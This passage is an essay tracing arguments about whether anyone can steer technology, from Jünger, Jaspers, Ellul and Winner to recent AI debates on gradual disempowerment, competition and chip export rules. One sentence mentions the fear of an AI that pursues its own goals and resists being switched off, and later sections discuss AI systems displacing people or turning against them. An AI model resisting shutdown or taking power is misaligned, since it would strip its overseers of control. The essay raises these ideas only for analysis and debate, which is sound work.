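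He was more cautious about war, asking whether the demand for total war proved that states were fighting for bare existence rather than gain. Elsewhere he was certain that people who had gained control over enormous natural forces would use them in their struggles for power. The war that began in September 1939 and ended with the atomic bomb went a long way towards confirming this. But the great powers have not fought a total war against each other since 1945, although they keep about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Jünger was right about the scale of the forces, but he underestimated how far fear of them might restrain those who held them.

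### Jaspers and Hermlin

The philosopher Karl Jaspers, in *Vom Ursprung und Ziel der Geschichte* (*The Origin and Goal of History*, 1949), accused Jünger of demonizing technology. He held that technology is "only a means, in itself neither good nor evil", and that everything depends on what people make of it and the conditions they set for it. This view did not come from complacency, since he warned against excessive faith in technology in the same book, and he and his Jewish wife had lived in danger of deportation under the Nazis.

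His views had also once been much closer to Jünger's. In 1931 he criticized the "rule of the apparatus" in modern mass society. According to the course site FutureLearn, he objected that the apparatus treats people as interchangeable performers of functions. After the war he came to regard technology as neutral. Jünger moved in the opposite direction, having begun by believing that human will controlled its machines.

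Jaspers thought that Jünger had mistaken the experience of war for a necessity of technology. Jünger's defenders can answer that he finished the first version before the Second World War began, but this only partly answers the objection, because he had fought in the First and revised the text during the Second. His examples also support Jaspers. To show that organization distributes poverty, Jünger chose besieged cities and blockaded countries, where an enemy causes the shortage. The objection therefore seriously weakens what he wrote about poverty and food, but it weakens his account of pillage much less, since most of the growth in mining and drilling has taken place in peacetime.

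Jaspers's own position has a gap on the question of cars. His claim that everything depends on what people make of technology assumes that they decide together. But buyers choose their cars individually, and the resulting traffic may be something none of them wanted.

The communist writer Stephan Hermlin was more dismissive, reading the book in 1947 as a product of decay. His reaction is understandable, since a former nationalist was telling the public of a ruined country that workers could expect no relief from owning the factories. But suspecting an argument because of where it comes from does not show which of its steps is wrong, and Jünger's claims about working hours or coal are true or false whatever his social class.

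### "Only a way through"

Jünger denied that he was an enemy of technology or of reason. He called the romantic rejection of machines a "mail-coach reverie" and pointed out that people live neither on islands nor in the jungle, so the apparatus can reach them anywhere. "There is no way back here," he wrote, "there is only a way through." This answers the charge of nostalgia, but it fits poorly with the end he predicted, because he described only ruin and nowhere that a way through could lead.

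Jünger also refused to offer remedies. He wrote in the preface that readers who expect an author to solve their difficulties want a *deus ex machina*, the god whom Greek dramatists lowered onto the stage to rescue the plot. He thought ready-made solutions were for inventors, and that there were none for living together with other people. The refusal fits his argument, since a general plan to repair society would have been one more piece of organization, and an author can reasonably describe a problem that he can't solve.

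Jünger had more to offer than he admitted. If use without care is robbery, people should restore what they use and leave alone what they cannot restore. He also wrote respectfully of the old reluctance to wound the earth, which he found in early farming customs and in the ceremonies people still held when they began building a house. A government could not work out how much copper to mine from either the rule or the reluctance, but both would give it a reason to consider the question.

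### The ecological reading

Later readers have valued this part of the book most. Klostermann explains that the book nevertheless slipped from public view in the 1970s, when the environment became a left-wing subject. Marchioni finds several central themes of that decade's political ecology in the book. In 1971 Jünger and the inventor Max Himmelheber founded *Scheidewege* ("Crossroads"), a journal of sceptical thought that published a good deal of ecological criticism.

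Like environmentalists, Jünger objected to poisoned water and exhausted soils, and he saw that a society which fences off nature reserves must be destroying nature elsewhere. But environmentalists came to rely on the kind of science he distrusted. He regarded biologists as mechanics who helped to exploit living things, and in 1969 he devoted a book, *Die vollkommene Schöpfung* ("The Perfect Creation"), to criticizing them. Rachel Carson, a marine biologist, had drawn on years of such research in 1962 to show what pesticides were doing to birds. Charles Keeling had been measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano since 1958, with an instrument that repeated the same operation day and night.

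## Whether anyone can steer technology, from Ellul to artificial intelligence

Carson showed what pesticides were doing to birds, and Keeling showed what fuels were doing to the air, but people can know about damage without being able to stop it. Jünger doubted that anyone could stop it, because he thought no one directs the apparatus as a whole. Several later writers shared his doubt but disagreed with him about what is expanding and why.

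### From machinery to method

Martin Heidegger moved furthest from Jünger's view of technology as an apparatus. Crew considers Heidegger's reading of Jünger in 1942 crucial to his philosophy of technology, but cites no letter or notebook to support this. A firmer link dates from November 1953, when both men spoke in a Munich lecture series on the arts in the technical age and Heidegger delivered "The Question Concerning Technology". He described technology there as a way of revealing the world, in which the Rhine appears as a supply of water power and a forest as a supply of cellulose. This way of revealing could outlast every power station, so Heidegger looked to reflection and art for a freer relation to technology, rather than to taxing or dismantling machines. Figures on coal or working hours could not prove him wrong, because a way of revealing, unlike an apparatus, does not consist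 of things that someone could count.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul stayed closer to what people can observe. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1954) argues that method, which Ellul called technique, is what expands. In a foreword to the English translation, the sociologist Robert K. Merton defines technique as "any complex of standardized means for attaining a predetermined result". An advertising campaign or an athlete's training plan is therefore as much a part of technique as a turbine is. Jünger treated organization as an effect of machinery, while Ellul treated both as forms of technique. Besieged cities rationed bread before there were engines, which is a difficulty for Jünger's account but not for Ellul's.

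One of Ellul's two explanations for the growth of technique was the "automatism of technical choice." He meant that once people can measure and compare methods, they no longer really choose between them. He thought that a surgeon or an engineer who knows the most efficient method has no more freedom than someone deciding whether four is more than three. People still select the method, but anyone with the same figures would select the same one.

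This holds only if everyone agrees on what to measure. In the mid-twentieth century, Japanese farmers harvested more grain per hectare than American farmers, but far less per worker. Each method was efficient where it was used, because Japan was short of land and America was short of labour. Someone has to decide whether to economize on land or labour, and whether to count the effects on the soil and the river as well, because the figures don't determine either choice.

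Ellul's other explanation was "self-augmentation". Thousands of people who have never met make small improvements, and an advance in one field is used in several others, as the internal combustion engine was in cars, aircraft and submarines. He concluded that technical progress is irreversible and grows geometrically. Merton summarizes: "no one wills it or arranges that it be so". The point about combination explains rapid growth better than Jünger's technician does. Irreversibility is more doubtful. Airlines carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until they retired Concorde in 2003, and have not done so since. Ellul could reply that Concorde was never efficient, given its fuel bills and its noise. But if the efficient method is whichever one people keep, we learn very little from the claim that the efficient method always wins.

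All this closely resembles Jünger's view, but that does not show that Ellul learned it from him. Ellul's translator, John Wilkinson, opens his introduction with a remark by Ernst Jünger, not Friedrich Georg.

### Drift and reverse adaptation

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) refers to Jünger's *The Failure of Technology* when he discusses the "myth of labor-saving technology", the suspicion that two centuries of inventions have not reduced people's toil overall. Winner also explains more carefully than Jünger what it could mean to say that technology is out of control.

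Political scientists usually ask who governs, but Winner thought they should also ask what governs, because large technical systems impose conditions on whoever is in charge. He called such systems "tools without handles". A person can pick up a hand drill and put it down, but depends on the electricity grid all day and has almost no say in how it runs. "We do not use technologies so much as live them," he wrote. Jünger had made much the same point about telephone subscribers.

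Winner uses the term "technological drift" for change that nobody intended, which happens because each innovation has consequences its makers did not foresee. He discusses the case of Sami reindeer herders in northern Finland, who began to buy snowmobiles in the 1960s because they could round up animals much faster than on skis. The machines and their fuel cost money that herders had not previously needed. Those who could not keep up lost their place in herding, and a fairly equal community became less equal. Each buyer had a sensible reason, and none intended this result.

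Winner used "reverse adaptation" for a different process, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. One of his examples is the speed-reading course, whose pupils come to value reading for its speed. On a larger scale, he argued, the organizations that run big systems control their markets, influence the officials who are supposed to regulate them, cultivate the needs they serve and point to crises that justify expansion. They also look for new missions to match their equipment. For example, an aerospace company with thousands of engineers and no contract has a strong reason to argue that the country needs another aircraft.

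When technology drifts, there may be nobody to hold responsible, whereas reverse adaptation involves particular people lobbying for particular projects, which other people can refuse. The American supersonic airliner, which Winner also discusses, had the support of the aircraft industry and the president, but Congress stopped paying for it in 1971.

Whether people will refuse depends on who is independent enough to object. Winner harshly criticized the economist John Kenneth Galbraith on this point. Galbraith had argued that committees of specialists run the modern corporation and bend public goals to its needs, yet he hoped that universities would bring reform. Winner pointed out that, by Galbraith's own analysis, the universities work for the same corporations and the state. Jünger had made a similar argument about specialists. Winner's own, more modest proposal was that people deliberately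 disconnect or take apart some of the systems they depend on, to learn what the systems do to them and whether they want them back. A household or a town could try this, but few people would support a town that switched off its hospital's power to learn from the experience.

### Why others have to follow

The herders also illustrate a mechanism that neither Ellul nor Jünger put at the centre. Once some herders had snowmobiles, the others had to buy them or fall behind. In 2015 Dafoe, a political scientist who works at Google DeepMind, made this the basis of a general theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. According to the theory, competition between states and between firms keeps technical development on a narrow path, even though everyone is free to leave it for a while.

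Historians who reject determinism often say that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to go through. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2025, Dafoe agreed that technology opens the door but said "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

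Japan offers a rough test of whether a society can steer technology. Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended the civil wars and restricted contact with foreigners, gunmaking declined for about two hundred years, although historians disagree about how far. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a generation Japan was building a modern army. The Japanese had known about guns throughout the decline but had faced no enemy who used them.

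The theory also explains why historians who study single inventions find much more choice than those who study whole centuries. Cyclists and manufacturers in the 1880s could argue about whether a bicycle should have one enormous wheel because the design didn't affect their country's chances in a war. A government had less freedom to decide against railways, because its country could lose a war without them.

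Dafoe argues that groups trying to shape history need a realistic idea of what is possible, so that they put their effort where it will last. He does not conclude that they should give up. On his account, the way to steer technology is to change the competition, by agreement or by force, since appeals to individual competitors will achieve little. Dafoe works for a leading AI company and so has an obvious interest in the view that nobody can stop AI, but he published the theory years before he joined, and the Japanese case does not depend on who cites it.

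### When the machines no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this argument to machines that can do nearly all human work. They cite Dafoe, but neither Jünger nor Ellul. They also quote a 2024 paper in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. This compulsion comes from rivals, whereas Ellul's automatism rests on calculation.

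They begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is easy to overlook, that these systems cannot run without people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and he has money to spend because someone pays for his work too. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have had some reason to school their subjects and avoid driving them to revolt.

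Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most of these tasks. A firm that insists on human staff then loses business to one that does not, and a state that insists on human staff risks falling behind its rivals. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers even less reason to hire them. Income moves from workers to the owners of machines and perhaps eventually to the machines' own operations. A government funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, much as some governments funded by oil revenue do today.

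Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines to pay everyone an income would shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for their living, so it would gain power over them as they lost power over it. They might remain rich but no longer decide much or, in a worse outcome, be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these to more profitable use.

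Jünger feared nearly the reverse, that the apparatus binds people because it needs them as parts, on its assembly lines and in its control rooms. A diesel ship imposes its watches on the crew, and he saw this only as a loss. But if the ship cannot sail without its crew, the crew can refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a ship with no crew, whose owner has no reason to ask where anyone else wants to go. If they are right, Jünger overlooked that the dependence he described as servitude also protected people. By 1939, Karel Čapek had already imagined an end to this dependence in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robots take over human work and people become superfluous.

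Others welcomed the prospect. Winner describes the philosopher Herbert Marcuse's view that industrial society suffers from incomplete automation, and that completing it would free workers from the machine. Marcuse was surely right that it would free them, but he did not ask what they would bargain with once their labour was no longer needed.

It is hard to say how much people's welfare depends on their being needed. Pensioners are the best counterexample to the idea that it does. Most of them do no paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of rich democracies, partly because old people vote. Norway has stayed democratic through half a century of great oil wealth. Both cases suggest that voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway had a solid democracy before it found oil.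 Neither case shows that a whole population could keep its power after losing its economic role, though Norway suggests that it is wise to have democratic institutions in place before that happens.

### Machines with goals of their own

Many people who worry about AI fear a machine that pursues its own goal and resists being switched off. Jünger does not describe such a machine. His automaton repeats its function, and he objects to machines doing what their builders intended. When he writes of vengeance after an accident, he attributes it to the forces of nature that people have suppressed.

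Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because the owners would still be competing. Making AI perfectly obedient would therefore remove the danger of a rebellious machine, but not the danger of gradual disempowerment or of Jünger's apparatus. The dangers could also combine, since people who had already handed their factories and armies to AI systems would struggle to resist one that turned against them.

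### Normal technology and human opposition

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species. They use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They count electricity as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be small. They expect people to stay in control because inventing a method is much faster than putting it to use. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Such delays give legislators, insurers and courts time to act.

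An announcement for a podcast with Kapoor, Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), describes AI as "more like electricity or the internet than a runaway superintelligence". The electricity supply was one of Jünger's examples of the apparatus, so the comparison will do little to reassure anyone who thinks that ordinary technology already escapes control.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes a different step in the inference. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically correct, because a slow start is compatible with almost any outcome. The reply also calls for steering, but by whichever side is ahead. It argues that the United States and the West must keep control over the direction of AI and must not slow their defences while adversaries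 speed up.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, and cites Winner and Dafoe to explain the term. He objects that their scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people who see a threat to their livelihoods usually organize against it. He expects serious conflict to begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people will act on what they expect. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

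The accusation is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and regulation, but argue that these will weaken as people become less necessary. They also believe that people can still intervene. But Jedlička has found a real gap in the timing. The scenario requires people to wait until they have lost their leverage, yet opposition is most likely to come early, and would be most effective then, while employers still need staff and governments still need soldiers.

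Jedlička also draws on the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy, which Merton published in 1948, long before he introduced Ellul to American readers. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Beliefs about technology can work in the same way. A company that expects every rival to keep developing a technology has a reason to keep developing it too, and by doing so it confirms what its rivals expected.

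### A pledge and a licence

In 2023 Anthropic, a leading AI company, promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

This is Dafoe's mechanism, described by a company subject to it. Jünger's technician plays no part in the explanation. The explanation may also be incomplete, since a company that sells access to its models has commercial reasons not to pause. One way to distinguish the motives would be to see whether the company supported a binding rule that also stopped its rivals, even to its own disadvantage. Whatever the motive, the decision is good evidence against relying on a promise that one competitor makes alone,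 but little evidence about rules that bind all competitors.

Governments can make such rules, and the United States has recently tightened one. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies. It had restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad.

Officials can attempt this because the production of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading chips. This concentration gives governments a handle, in Winner's sense, on at least this technology. The rule therefore counts against the strong claim that nobody can steer technology, because a government is deciding where a large amount of computing power may go.

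But it is steering the competitors more than the technology. The rule affects who can build powerful AI systems but doesn't specify what they should build or how fast. It could slow Chinese developers for some years. It also gives China another reason to make its own chips, which it was already doing. In 2024 its government set up a 344 billion yuan fund for the industry, the third since 2014. The rule came into force only a few weeks ago, so nobody can know yet which effect will be larger.

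Much depends on how Americans use any lead they gain. A country that is well ahead can slow down and test its systems more thoroughly, or it can decide that the lead is too valuable to risk, which is the attitude *AI is not normal technology* recommends. In the second case, the rule would be part of the race and would probably speed it up once China had its own chips.

Governments have restrained a technology despite competition before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out the chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside, so a country gained little by refusing to join. Chip licences could help with a similar agreement on AI, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are and who is using them. But the countries that wrote the ozone treaty also gave up the chemicals, while the American rule leaves American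 developers free to build as fast as they like.
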